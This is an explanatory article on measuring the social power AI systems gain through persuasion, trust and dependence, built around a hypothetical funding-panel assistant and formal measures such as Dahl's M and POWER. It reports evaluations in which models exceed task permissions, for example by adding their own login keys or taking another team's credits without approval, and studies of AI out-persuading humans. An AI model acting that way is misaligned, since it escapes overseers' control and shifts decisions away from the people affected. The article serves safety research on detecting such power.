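# Measuring the power AI systems gain through influence, trust and human dependence

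## Power held through people and power held through resources

Power, broadly, is the capacity to cause or prevent effects. An AI system can have resource power, which comes from things it holds, such as money, computing capacity or access rights. It can also have social power, which comes from what people believe, need or defer to, so that the system affects their decisions. Social power is broader than the political scientist Joseph Nye's "soft power", which rests on attraction. People may defer to a system they do not find attractive, for instance because nobody else has read the relevant files.

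AI safety researchers care about power because a system with goals its developers didn't intend can do more damage the more power it has. Most of their tests measure resource power, so a system can score close to zero and still decide much of what happens around it.

### Measuring power when the goals are unknown

Nobody can yet reliably find out what an AI system is trying to do, which would be the obvious way to judge whether it is dangerous. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers cannot dependably train AI systems to behave as intended or explain why they produce particular outputs. One reason is that the mathematical objective used in training captures only some of what the developers want. For example, a model may learn to predict the next word of a text when the developers want a product that gives people accurate help.

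Goals are also hard to infer from behaviour. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compares language models with animals, whose drives an observer can mostly guess because feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most situations. An observer of a language model does not know which drives to assume, if it has any, and often does not know what it believes, so many combinations of goal and belief fit the same behaviour. Good behaviour does not prove that a system has good goals, since a system with bad goals may be helpful because helpfulness serves them. For this reason, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) treats good behaviour as a signal of alignment that weakens as systems become more capable.

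There may be a way around the problem. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that certain things raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. This is the instrumental convergence thesis, and power is the standard example. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) illustrates it with a system that manages a company's supply chain. Such a system might keep its options open and gather resources simply because that makes for an efficient supply chain, without wanting power in any human sense. If the thesis is right, an observer can set the question of goals aside and watch for gains in power. What the observer needs is a goal-independent measure, one that can be taken without knowing what the system is trying to achieve. (The best-known formal version, POWER, averages how well an agent could do from a given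 position over many possible goals.)

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that Bostrom's thesis conflates the claim that power would help with many goals with the claim that agents will pursue it. He argues that the second does not follow from the first, because agents have several goals at once and will not sacrifice all the others to one of them. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument that AI will disempower humanity needs the even stronger claim that agents will pursue power to a catastrophic degree.

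If Thorstad's objection is right, a gain in power is poor evidence that a system has bad goals, or that it sought the gain at all. A goal-independent measure can still help estimate what is at stake if the system's goals turn out to be bad. For that, it is enough that power helps with many goals, however the system gained it.

### What evaluations usually count

Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, tested seven leading models as system administrators on an isolated Linux machine, with 2,800 tasks in all. They looked for any permissions or resources a model took beyond what each task strictly required. A model told to configure remote login, for example, might also add its own key to the administrator account to get back in later. Their categories of power-seeking are self-preservation, increased autonomy, resource acquisition, modification of the environment and concealment. After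 correcting their automated judges against human labels, they estimated power-seeking rates of between 0 and about 5 percent per model. The judges caught every case in a control run whose prompts openly called for power-seeking, so the low rates are probably not due to judges missing blatant cases.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on office-like tasks with an official route and a tempting shortcut. In one task, a cloud budget is running out, and the model can request an extension or take credits from another team without approval. In another, it can submit a training job under an account that is not its own. The models took such a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). When the researchers blocked the official route, the rate rose 15.7 percentage points above the baseline.

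Resources suit this kind of test well. Cloud credits come in units, belong to a team, and leave a ledger entry when transferred, and a permission can be checked in the configuration file. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues could therefore score their runs mainly with scripts that inspected the state of the machine, without interpreting what the model had written about its reasons. Scripts like these can't measure how far a committee trusts its briefings, because no file records it.

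Some tests do mention influence over people. The power-seeking rubric in *Cortex* (2026) has a judge model rate answers from 1 to 4, with higher scores for answers that express a desire for power or describe the ability to influence people or critical decisions as valuable. But the rubric only measures what a model says it wants, and a model could sincerely disclaim any desire for influence while advising a committee that follows all of its advice.

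All three tests also check whether a model tries to acquire something. A model can gain social power without trying to, because people can give it that power without being asked.

### An assistant that advises a funding panel

In a hypothetical case, a regional health authority has a seven-member panel that decides which clinics to fund. In each round, forty clinics apply and there is money for ten. An AI assistant reads the applications, writes a one-page brief on each and ranks them. The panel then votes, and four votes decide an award. The assistant has a fixed amount of computing capacity and no budget. It can read the applications but cannot alter any record or move any money.

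After two years, the ten top-ranked clinics are nearly always the ten that get funded. The assistant's recommendations determine where the money goes, but an audit of the kind in *SysAdmin* would not detect this, because the assistant has no more permissions or computing capacity than on its first day.

The assistant may only seem to influence the panel, because it might just be good at guessing what the panel would have chosen anyway. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl gives an intuitive definition of power: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. In his example, a man who stands on a street corner and commands every driver to keep to the right has no power over them, even though they all do so, because they would have kept right without him. A policeman who sends traffic left at a junction does have power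 over the drivers, because they would normally have gone straight ahead.

Dahl turned this into a measure. Let p₁ be the probability that B responds in a certain way when A acts, and p₂ the probability of the same response when A does not act. The amount of A's power over B, for that response and that means, is

M = p₁ − p₂.

Suppose the panel would fund a clinic with probability 0.8 if the assistant recommends it, and with probability 0.3 if the same application arrives without a recommendation. Then M is 0.5. If both probabilities are 0.8, M is zero, even if the awards closely match the ranking. In practice, p₂, the probability without a recommendation, is hard to estimate, because once the assistant ranks every application, nobody sees what the panel would have done without it.

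Dahl points out that M, one of the early formal measures of social power, does not depend on A's intent. Someone has to choose which response counts as positive, but that choice need not reflect A's purposes. Dahl confined the relation to human beings, mainly to keep the problem manageable, so applying M to software extends his definition. The arithmetic still works, because M depends only on how B's responses change.

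Dahl also requires that A's act come before B's response, which helps identify who is actually in charge. In his example of the XYZ Corporation, the president announces each new policy and the top officials comply at once, so the president appears to be in charge. But the head of the sales department had proposed every one of those policies to the president beforehand. The chair of the clinic panel, who reads out the awards, may be in the same position as the president, and only a dated record of who proposed what would show whether this is so.

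### Four forms of social power

An assistant can reach an M of 0.5 in at least four ways. We can't tell from M alone which one occurred, and each needs its own kind of measurement.

The assistant may change a member's vote by persuading her. Suppose she opposed a rural clinic, then read in the brief how far patients would have to travel without it and found the argument good. In a chapter of Cartwright (1959), *Studies in Social Power*, the psychologists John French and Bertram Raven separate influence through the content of a message from influence through the standing of its source. They expected changes produced by content to depend less on the source afterwards, so the member would probably still favour the clinic if the authority switched the assistant off.

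It may also be that the panel cannot do without the assistant. Say the authority's two grant analysts have left, and reading forty applications unaided would cost each member three weeks. The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, built a whole theory on this situation. In his account A's dependence on B rises with how much A cares about goals that B helps A to reach, and falls with how easily A could reach them elsewhere, once the costs of the alternatives are included. Power is the same quantity from the other side:

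P(A over B) = D(B on A).

This holds even if nobody on the panel believes or likes the assistant. If the authority hires two new analysts, the assistant's power falls although the assistant hasn't changed. Emerson defines power as the resistance from B that A could overcome, so it shows only when A demands something B would rather refuse. A panel that agrees with its assistant for two years may depend on it heavily without anyone having had a reason to notice.

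A system can also hold a trusted position, a role in which people normally accept its output without an independent check. French and Raven list five bases of power, each resting on how the influenced person sees or relates to the other party. Reward power and coercive power require the ability to hand out benefits or punishments, which the assistant lacks. Referent power comes from identification with the other party and probably plays little part on a funding panel. The remaining two, expert and legitimate power, describe the assistant well. Expert power arises when people think the source knows the subject and trust it to tell the truth. Legitimate power arises when they accept that the source has a right to prescribe, for example because a body they recognise has appointed it. If the health authority's rules make the ranking the starting point for discussion, the assistant has some of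 both. French and Raven thought that expert power is narrow in range and that attempts to use it outside that range reduce it. If the assistant began to advise the panel on foreign policy, the panel might check its clinic rankings more closely.

In all of these cases the panel at least considers the clinic. The assistant may instead control what the members consider, and in time what they believe and want. If the panel has time to discuss only the top fifteen applications, the other twenty-five clinics lose without a vote, and the minutes contain no disagreement about them. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) criticised political scientists who looked for power only where people make decisions, and so missed "nondecision-making", the practice of confining decisions to safe issues. On the panel, this takes the form of agenda control, meaning power over which options and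 facts reach the people who decide.

Steven Lukes went further in *Power: A Radical View* (1974), where he suggested that the supreme exercise of power is to get others to have the desires you want them to have. This could happen slowly on the panel. If every brief opens with the cost per patient, the members may come to think that the purpose of funding is to keep that cost low, and the ranking will then match their sincere wishes. Social Theory Applied's *social theory and the problem of power pt 4 the 3rd dimension* (2013) reports Lukes's definition, which is that one party has exercised power over another if its effect on the other goes against the other's interests. This standard is difficult to apply because it requires a view of what the panel's interests really are. It is easier to tell whether the members' criteria have shifted since the assistant arrived, and an observer can do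 that without deciding what the panel's interests are.

The four forms overlap, and one can turn into another. Emerson describes "cost reduction", in which the weaker party changes its values so that complying hurts less, though the imbalance can remain. Panel members who at first resented relying on the ranking might come to regard checking it as a waste of public money, in which case their dependence would also have changed what they want.

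### Why an inventory can miss social power

Emerson thought that most discussions of power made the basic error of treating it as an attribute of a person or group. He considered the statement "X has power" empty unless it specifies over whom. Wealth and skill may matter in one relation and be useless in another, so he left them out of his general theory.

Bachrach and Baratz make the same point with an armed sentry. A man in uniform approaches, the sentry orders him to halt, and he halts. But he is a trained soldier who obeys sentries on principle and would have stopped for an unarmed one, so the gun did no work. A second man ignores the order, tries to smash through the gate and dies. The gun worked perfectly and the sentry still did not get compliance. An inventory of the sentry's equipment would read the same in both cases. (Bachrach and Baratz themselves reserve the word "power" for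 compliance under threat, and would say that the assistant has influence or authority. Their argument about the gun does not depend on that choice of words.)

For the clinic panel, the relevant facts are therefore mostly about the panel itself: whether its members check the briefs, what else they could use, and how many applications they see. A complete list of the assistant's permissions contains none of these facts. They are also hard to add up into a total. Dahl compares his own power to bring ten students to a Friday examination with the power of the New Haven police to stop about half the students who park near his office from overstaying the time limit. He concludes that no single scale can validly combine the kind of response, the number of people and the change in probability.

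Peter Morriss called the reduction of power to resources the "vehicle fallacy", but Dowding answers that it need not be a fallacy, depending on how one measures the resources. That seems fair, since an inventory that listed "the trust of four panel members" among the assistant's assets would be accurate. But someone would have to study the panel to learn that the assistant had that trust, and counting permissions and computing capacity was supposed to make such a study unnecessary.

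Social power can also grow while the inventory stays constant. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an AI system that can do nothing except give advice. A number ε, between 0 and 1, stands for the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice; the rest is what the person would have done anyway. After each exchange it changes to

ε′ = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),

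where η is how strongly the message builds reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades. Put in some invented values for the panel: ε starts at 0.2, η is 0.1 and δ is 0.02. After one round ε is 0.276, after ten it is about 0.66, and it levels off at η/(η + δ), or 0.83. The assistant has acquired nothing in the meantime that an auditor could list. Oberman describes the process as the advice-giver's analogue of resource acquisition.

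The model is deliberately crude. It leaves out the person who hears the advice and uses it to form a different plan, and it represents every kind of compliance with one number. It is not evidence about how fast real panels come to rely on real assistants. It does suggest that growing reliance may be hard to detect early, because in the model a message can build reliance while recommending exactly what the person would have done anyway. An auditor who compared each of the assistant's early rankings with the panel's own preferences could find no difference, even while the panel was learning not to check the rankings.

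## Defining power without knowing what the system wants

Dahl's M measures power over one response at a time, such as whether the panel funds a particular clinic. An observer who doesn't know the assistant's goals can't tell which response to watch, and so needs a measure that covers many outcomes. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proposed such a measure, POWER, which averages over many possible goals. It formalizes the philosophical view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals.

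### The POWER formula

The calculation assumes a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states one step at a time. At each step the agent takes an action, and the current state and the action together fix the probabilities of the next state. The POWER of a state s is

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V∗(s) − R(s)].

- s is the agent's current state.
- R is a reward function, which gives every state a number. It stands for one possible goal.
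- γ is the discount rate, between 0 and 1. A reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as one now.
- V∗(s) is the optimal value, meaning the total discounted reward the agent collects from s onwards if it acts as well as possible for the goal R.
- E is the average over many reward functions, which come from a probability distribution that the observer chooses.

The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in the current state s, because the agent can no longer influence it. The discount weights on later steps add up to γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying the remaining total by the inverse, (1 − γ)/γ, gives an average reward per step, which doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

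If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent in a state it can never leave, such as being switched off, has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw. If the agent can stay in either of two states, its POWER is 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. If it can stay in one but must leave the other after each visit, its POWER is about 0.58 when γ is close to 1.

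The formula has no term for money, computing capacity or access rights. These raise POWER only if they let the agent reach better futures, and people's willingness to go along with the agent can raise it in the same way. In the model, people's reactions are part of the environment. When an assistant recommends a clinic and a committee then votes for it, that is a move from one state to another, just like a door opening when a robot turns the handle. POWER therefore includes social power in principle. The blog post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* quotes the philosopher Faridun Sattarov's definition of power as a capacity to bring about "relevant social, political, or moral outcomes".

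*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) includes an example in which all of the power is social. A group of friends ordering pizza all want mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that if any one of them suggested something else, the others would agree. Tarsney measures power by the range of outcomes an agent could bring about, so each friend has absolute power over the order.

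The observer has to supply a model of how people respond. In Pac-Man, one of the environments Turner and colleagues discuss, the rules determine what happens after every move. There are no such rules for what seven panel members do after reading a brief, and their responses can change as they come to rely on the assistant.

### A worked example with three clinics

Suppose the assistant is about to recommend one of three clinics, and the panel will fund one of them. The assistant's goal gives each clinic an independent reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The panel follows the recommendation with probability p and otherwise picks one of the three at random.

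The award is final, so whichever state the panel chooses lasts for ever. The factor (1 − γ)/γ then cancels against the sum of future rewards, and POWER is simply the average reward of the clinic that gets the money. The assistant does best by recommending the clinic with the highest reward. The highest of n uniform draws averages n/(n + 1), which is 0.75 for three clinics, and a clinic picked at random averages 0.5. So

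POWER = p × 0.75 + (1 − p) × 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.25p.

POWER is 0.55 if the panel follows one recommendation in five and 0.725 if it follows nine in ten. The assistant has the same computing capacity, money and access in both cases.

An assistant that the panel ignores still scores 0.5, because even a random award serves its goal to some degree, so only the excess over 0.5 reflects influence. In this example the excess is proportional to Dahl's M. The panel funds a recommended clinic with probability p + (1 − p)/3 and would fund it with probability 1/3 if the assistant were silent, so M is 2p/3. POWER is more useful than M when there are many outcomes, or when a decision now affects what the assistant can bring about later.

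### Latitude

An observer can't infer the assistant's power from the share of its recommendations that the panel follows. Suppose the panel has already settled on a favourite clinic and will accept a recommendation only if it names that clinic. If the assistant has learned to guess the favourite, the panel will follow every recommendation it makes. Its POWER is still 0.5, the same as if the panel never listened, because the same clinic gets the money whatever the assistant recommends.

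Latitude is how far a recommendation can depart from what people would otherwise have chosen and still be followed. The panel in this example gives the assistant none. A panel that will accept its own first or second choice gives some, but not complete, latitude. The figures below assume that the assistant's goal is unrelated to the panel's preferences and that the assistant recommends only what the panel will accept.

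| What the panel will accept | Override rate | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Only its first choice | 0% | 0.50 |
| Its first or second choice | 0% | 0.67 |
| Any of the three clinics | 0% | 0.75 |

The override rate, the share of recommendations that people reject or change, is zero in every row. A record of Tarsney's friends would also be uninformative, because they order mushrooms and green peppers every time and nobody uses the power to change the order. In both cases, the power depends on what would happen after a recommendation that nobody has made yet.

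Two years of agreement between the ranking and the awards therefore show little about the assistant's latitude. The informative cases are those where the assistant recommended something the panel would otherwise have refused. These may be rare, which is one reason to create them with seeded-error tests, where an evaluator plants wrong recommendations and counts how many the panel accepts. Latitude can also differ between decisions. A panel might let the assistant swap the tenth and eleventh clinics on the list without reviewing the change, but refuse to let it drop the only maternity clinic in the region.

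Turner and colleagues also note that an agent may not know how to use the options it has. Any reader could, in a sense, choose the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that readers have the power to win the lottery. Similarly, some paragraph might persuade the panel to fund even the weakest clinic, and the standard formula counts that paragraph toward the assistant's power whether or not the assistant could ever find it.

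Their remedy is to replace the best possible behaviour with the best behaviour the agent knows. In one example, an agent could reach five end states, but two of them each require one specific action out of an astronomical number. With uniform rewards, an agent that acts at random scores 0.5, one that knows how to reach three of the end states scores 0.75, and one that knows how to reach all five scores 0.83. An assistant's social power can therefore grow when its developer installs a more capable model, even if the panel's trust hasn't changed.

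### Social power in text games

MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark published by Pan and colleagues in 2023, quantifies social power using 134 text-based games in which the player reads scenes and chooses actions from a list. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the benchmark measures power. Its more than 572,000 scenes are labeled for four sources of power: physical energy in watts, money, influence on the well-being of others, and social influence, which means effects on the social status of the player or other characters. An agent's power is the total of these labels over a playthrough, averaged over several playthroughs.

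The annotators could do this because such a game comes with every choice, and each character's reaction to it, already written by its author. Nobody has to estimate how people would respond. An observer of the clinic panel has to make that estimate, because the panel's reactions aren't written in advance.

The score also differs from POWER because it adds up effects along the routes an agent took, so an agent that could have swayed the king but never tried gets no credit for that ability. Another difference is that the score adds watts to money and status, and Dahl thought no single scale could support that kind of total.

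Mujtaba and colleagues ran agents on ten of the games and scaled the scores so that an agent choosing at random would get 100. An agent trained only to win points scored 151 for money, 167 for social influence and 173 for physical power. They then trained classifiers to predict the labels from the text of a scene and an action, with an average accuracy of about 89 percent, and used them to steer the trained agent. When the classifiers fully controlled its actions, its social score fell to 58, but it collected only about 12 percent of the available points, down from 30 percent without steering and about the same as random play. So software can learn to recognise social power in a game, at least well enough to avoid it. Mujtaba and colleagues warn that games do not capture the full complexity of real decisions.

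Other recent work covers social power only partly or not at all. *Human Values Matter* (2026) studies simulated communities of language-model agents and defines power-seeking as action aimed mainly at gaining more control, influence or surplus resources than short-term survival requires. This definition includes influence, but the paper's examples are attacks, factory seizures and mergers to control wages, and the community members are language models, not people. None of the five categories that Azarm and colleagues scored covers influence over people.

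Researchers have made more progress in dropping the labels. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) presents a method that needs only a record of what the agent saw and did. It estimates empowerment, an older relative of POWER that measures how much an agent's actions affect which states come later. The method converts the text into numerical vectors and trains a network to estimate, in bits, how much better one can predict later observations from the current observation and the action than from the current observation alone.

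In one experiment, researchers removed the automatic login from a simulated shop's administration site, so the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page. A GPT-4o agent logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.268 bits when the agent typed valid credentials and −0.094 bits when it typed invalid ones. (True empowerment cannot be negative; the minus sign comes from the approximation.) The method thus detected a gain in access without any prior information that logins matter.

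A login is resource power, however, and Song and colleagues say that empowerment does not capture indirect influence over other agents' beliefs, decisions and actions. One could in principle feed the panel's votes into the same method, but it needs a lot of data. Song and colleagues used 800 or more runs for each of their simple games, and a panel that makes a few dozen awards a year would take decades to supply as many.

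### Measuring the power of the people instead

Turner and colleagues say they do not yet formally understand when an agent that seeks POWER will disempower others. The pizza example shows that seeking POWER need not disempower others, since all the friends have absolute power at once. An observer worried about the panel might therefore do better to measure the panel's power directly.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, do this without guessing what people want. They designed their measure as an objective for AI systems to pursue, but an observer could also use it to keep watch. For each goal g that a person might have, let V(g) be the probability that the person would reach it, given how the AI system and everyone else behave. The person's power, in bits, is

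W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over all the goals and ζ is a number greater than 1 that favours reliable outcomes. With ζ = 2, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power. Someone who can only choose which of two coins to toss has 0 bits, although four outcomes are within reach.

Unlike POWER, this measure includes a model of how people respond. With some probability a person acts out of habit, and otherwise they choose better actions more often than worse ones, but not always the best one. Plain empowerment favours offering people as many options as possible, whereas in Heitzig and Potham's model too many options lead to mistakes. The best number is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably the person chooses. If β and ζ are both 2, that is about six options.

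We can apply the measure to the three clinics by treating the panel as one person with three possible goals, one for each clinic. A panel that can fund whichever clinic it wants has log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, of power. If it instead follows the assistant out of habit with probability p, and the recommendations are unrelated to what the panel wants, it gets what it wants with probability 1 − p + p/3. Its power is then 1.17 bits when p is 0.2 and −1.06 bits when p is 0.9, which is worse than facing a single fixed outcome (0 bits). But if the assistant always recommends what the panel wants, the panel keeps its 1.58 bits at any value of p. The assistant's POWER is 0.725 at p = 0.9 in both cases, so telling power-seeking from usefulness depends heavily on whose power one measures.

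Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small grid world with one robot and one simulated person behind a locked door. The robot's only objective was to increase the person's power. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without any information about where the person wanted to go. Heitzig and Potham call this a proof of concept.

The measure also has gaps that matter for social power. A panel that can get what it wants only with the assistant's help scores as highly as one that could manage alone. To discourage such dependence, Heitzig and Potham would have the system assume a small chance that it will one day start acting at random or against human power. They also found that a system pursuing their objective might give people false beliefs about how others will behave, if those beliefs made people more likely to reach their goals.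 Some of the model's assumptions about people are meant to give the system good incentives. For example, the model assumes that people expect the worst action the system has not committed to avoid. Heitzig and Potham say this assumption is not meant to be realistic. To measure a real panel's power, an observer would have to replace it with evidence about how the panel's members behave.

### Does the choice of possible goals decide the answer?

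One objection to POWER is that it still depends on goals, because someone has to choose the distribution of goals to average over. Turner and colleagues concede that the choice matters. If every goal in the distribution places all its reward on being switched off, being switched off has the highest POWER. In the clinic example, if every goal favours clinic A and the panel always funds clinic A, the assistant gets a perfect score even if it does nothing.

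They reply by comparing states under every relabelling of which state gets which reward. Suppose one panel would accept a recommendation for A or B, and another only for C. A system that values only C does better with the second panel. If the labels are switched so that it values only A, or only B, it does better with the first panel, which therefore wins two of the three comparisons. They prove that if one state's options include a relabelled copy of another's, the first state wins at least as many of these comparisons as it loses, whatever distribution over goals one starts from.

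Thorstad objects that an agent acts on its own values and not on relabelled versions of them, so the vote among those versions is a poor guide to what any particular agent will do. He seems to be right. Turner and colleagues themselves give an example in which one move leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the move with less POWER is better for two thirds of goals. They also note that some relabellings may be more likely than others, partly because developers usually try to specify good goals. But these points don't matter to an observer who only wants to know what the assistant could do.

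Another of Thorstad's objections is harder to set aside. He imagines replacing the single switched-off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the theorem's logic, most goals would then favour going to Dreamland, merely because the modeller put more states there. The same thing can happen on the panel. Suppose an assistant has no say over which clinic gets the money but chooses among ten wordings for the award letter. If each wording counts as a separate outcome with its own independent reward, the assistant's POWER is 10/11, or 0.91, compared with only 0.75 for an assistant that decides which of the three clinics to fund.

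Song and colleagues ran into this problem in practice. On a set of customer-service tasks for a retailer, smaller models scored higher on empowerment than larger ones because they made up various invalid commands and got a different error message each time.

The observer can fix this by listing only outcomes that people care about, such as which clinics get money, and leaving out the wording of letters. Choosing these outcomes requires a value judgement, as Dahl's M did, but the judgement is about what matters to the health authority, so the observer can make it without knowing the assistant's goals.

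Even with an agreed list of outcomes, some kinds of power can't be put in a fixed order. To represent total ignorance about an agent's goals, Tarsney assumes only that no outcome is favoured in advance, that no set of goals is ruled out, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. He proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict, from these assumptions alone, which of two positions a random agent is more likely to choose.

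His proof carries over to the three clinics. Suppose one assistant can keep a clinic of its choice off the shortlist, after which the panel picks at random between the other two. Another assistant can only promote a clinic, which raises that clinic's chance to 60 percent and leaves the others with 20 percent each. If the goal is easy to satisfy, with a reward of 1 for two of the clinics and 0 for the third, exclusion is worth 1 and promotion 0.8. If the goal is harder to satisfy, with a reward of 1 for only one clinic and 0 for the others, exclusion is worth 0.5 and promotion 0.6. If each clinic's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, exclusion is worth slightly more on average, at 0.625 against 0.60, but that ranking mostly reflects the choice of distribution.

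Other comparisons don't depend on that choice. When the panel goes from following one recommendation in five to following nine in ten, the assistant can still produce every set of odds it could before, by randomising its recommendations, and it can also push the odds further in every direction. Tarsney proves that this kind of position is better for any goal that isn't indifferent between all outcomes, provided the agent maximises expected reward. So POWER would rise under any distribution of such goals, although the size of the rise, from 0.55 to 0.725, depends on the uniform rewards. An observer can therefore be fairly confident that an assistant has gained power when the panel and the decision stay the same, but should be much more careful about saying that control of the shortlist gives it more power than a persuasive brief does.

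## Measuring how far a system can change minds

POWER and the measure by Heitzig and Potham both need an estimate of how people respond to a system. Researchers can estimate this experimentally for persuasion. A system's persuasive effect is the change in attitude or behaviour from talking with it, compared with a control group. This is close to Dahl's M, because the control group shows how people would have responded without the system.

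In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, Gausen similarly defines influence as an AI system convincing people to do, believe or feel something they otherwise wouldn't. Automated tests can find persuasive arguments in a model's output, but they can't measure how well those arguments work, because that depends on the reader and what they already think. Gausen therefore regards randomised trials with human participants as the gold standard, though they take more effort than automated tests.

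### The steps of a persuasion experiment

The largest such experiment so far is by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which *Science* published. It involved 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political positions. Its design is typical:

1. Participants rate their agreement with three statements about a randomly assigned issue, from 0 to 100.
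2. A computer assigns them at random to a persuasive conversation or to a control group.
3. In the persuasive group, a model argues for a position that the researchers have chosen. Conversations could run from 2 to 10 turns and lasted nine minutes on average.
4. Participants rate the same statements again.
5. The researchers subtract the control group's average final rating from the persuasive group's, adjusting for the first ratings to make the estimate more precise.
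6. Some weeks or months later, they ask the participants to rate the statements once more.

The control group is necessary because people's ratings can change even when nobody argues with them. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), an AI model argued with people against a conspiracy theory they believed. Only people who rated their belief at 50 or more could take part, and ratings selected for being high tend to fall a little when measured again. Participants who chatted with the AI about an unrelated topic lowered their belief by 1.4 points. Those who discussed their theory lowered it by 14.6, so the effect was about 13 points.

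Uneven dropout can also distort the result, since the people who leave may be the ones who found the system irritating. In that experiment, 5.1 percent left after starting the debunking conversation, compared with 2.4 percent in the control group. When Costello and colleagues counted everyone who left as unmoved, the effect fell only to 12.5 points.

What an experiment measures depends on what its comparison group does. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), some participants watched an unrelated video, some watched a human advocate speak for 30 to 60 seconds, and others talked with a chatbot. Comparing the chatbot with the unrelated video measures its whole effect, while comparing it with the advocate measures its advantage over one alternative, although the chatbot may also have held people's attention for longer. If a human analyst would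 otherwise write the clinic panel's briefs, the difference between the assistant's effect and the analyst's is the more useful measure.

The measured effect also depends on which issues are chosen. People who already agree completely can't move further up the scale, so for one part of their study Hackenburg and colleagues picked issues with moderate initial support. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, were studying what weakens persuasion, so they chose 60 issues on which chatbots had already proved fairly persuasive. The 12.6-point shift in their control group therefore doesn't estimate the effect on a typical issue. An evaluator who wants a general figure should assign positions at random from a wide and balanced set. This also makes the measure goal-independent, because it shows how far a system can move people in directions it did not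 choose.

Evaluators can measure persuasion by changes in attitudes or in actions, and the results can differ. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked participants to sign real petitions with their name and email address. Talking with an AI model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. But across 15 versions of the AI in the first study, the effect on attitudes was almost uncorrelated with the effect on signing (a correlation of 0.05). An evaluator who tests only attitudes could therefore misjudge which systems most affect behaviour.

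### AI against human persuaders

A model that beats a random survey participant might still lose to a professional. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with increasingly skilled people in four preregistered studies, meaning the researchers recorded their plans before collecting data. The studies covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten UK policy positions by text with a human or an AI, without being told which. The control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

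| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Laypeople selected by tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The human persuaders had several advantages. The selected laypeople were the best of 1,154 entrants in a four-round persuasion tournament. The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers.

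After the first study, 43 of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their effect afterwards was 9.7 points, the highest of any human group, but the improvement was not statistically significant and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared only when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. The debaters had written 54 words per message in about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. With messages of about 55 words and a delay of 92 seconds, the AI's lead was 0.0 points (95 percent confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

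The fourth study measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

These effects mostly wore off. Five to ten months after the conversations on policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation study, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. In the 2025 experiment, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained after one month.

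Which figure matters depends on when people decide. If the clinic panel votes an hour after reading the briefs, the immediate effect matters. The later figure better indicates whether a single conversation changes what members think a good clinic is, though nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

For latitude, the average shift is less informative than the share of initial opponents who changed their minds, since these people would otherwise have refused. After talking with the AI, 48 percent of them supported the position, compared with between 24 and 34 percent in the human groups.

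### Information density

The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much information it can fit into a conversation. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation when it could write freely, and about 12 under the limits on length and speed. Across 13 human and AI conditions, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no clear difference between AI and human persuaders.

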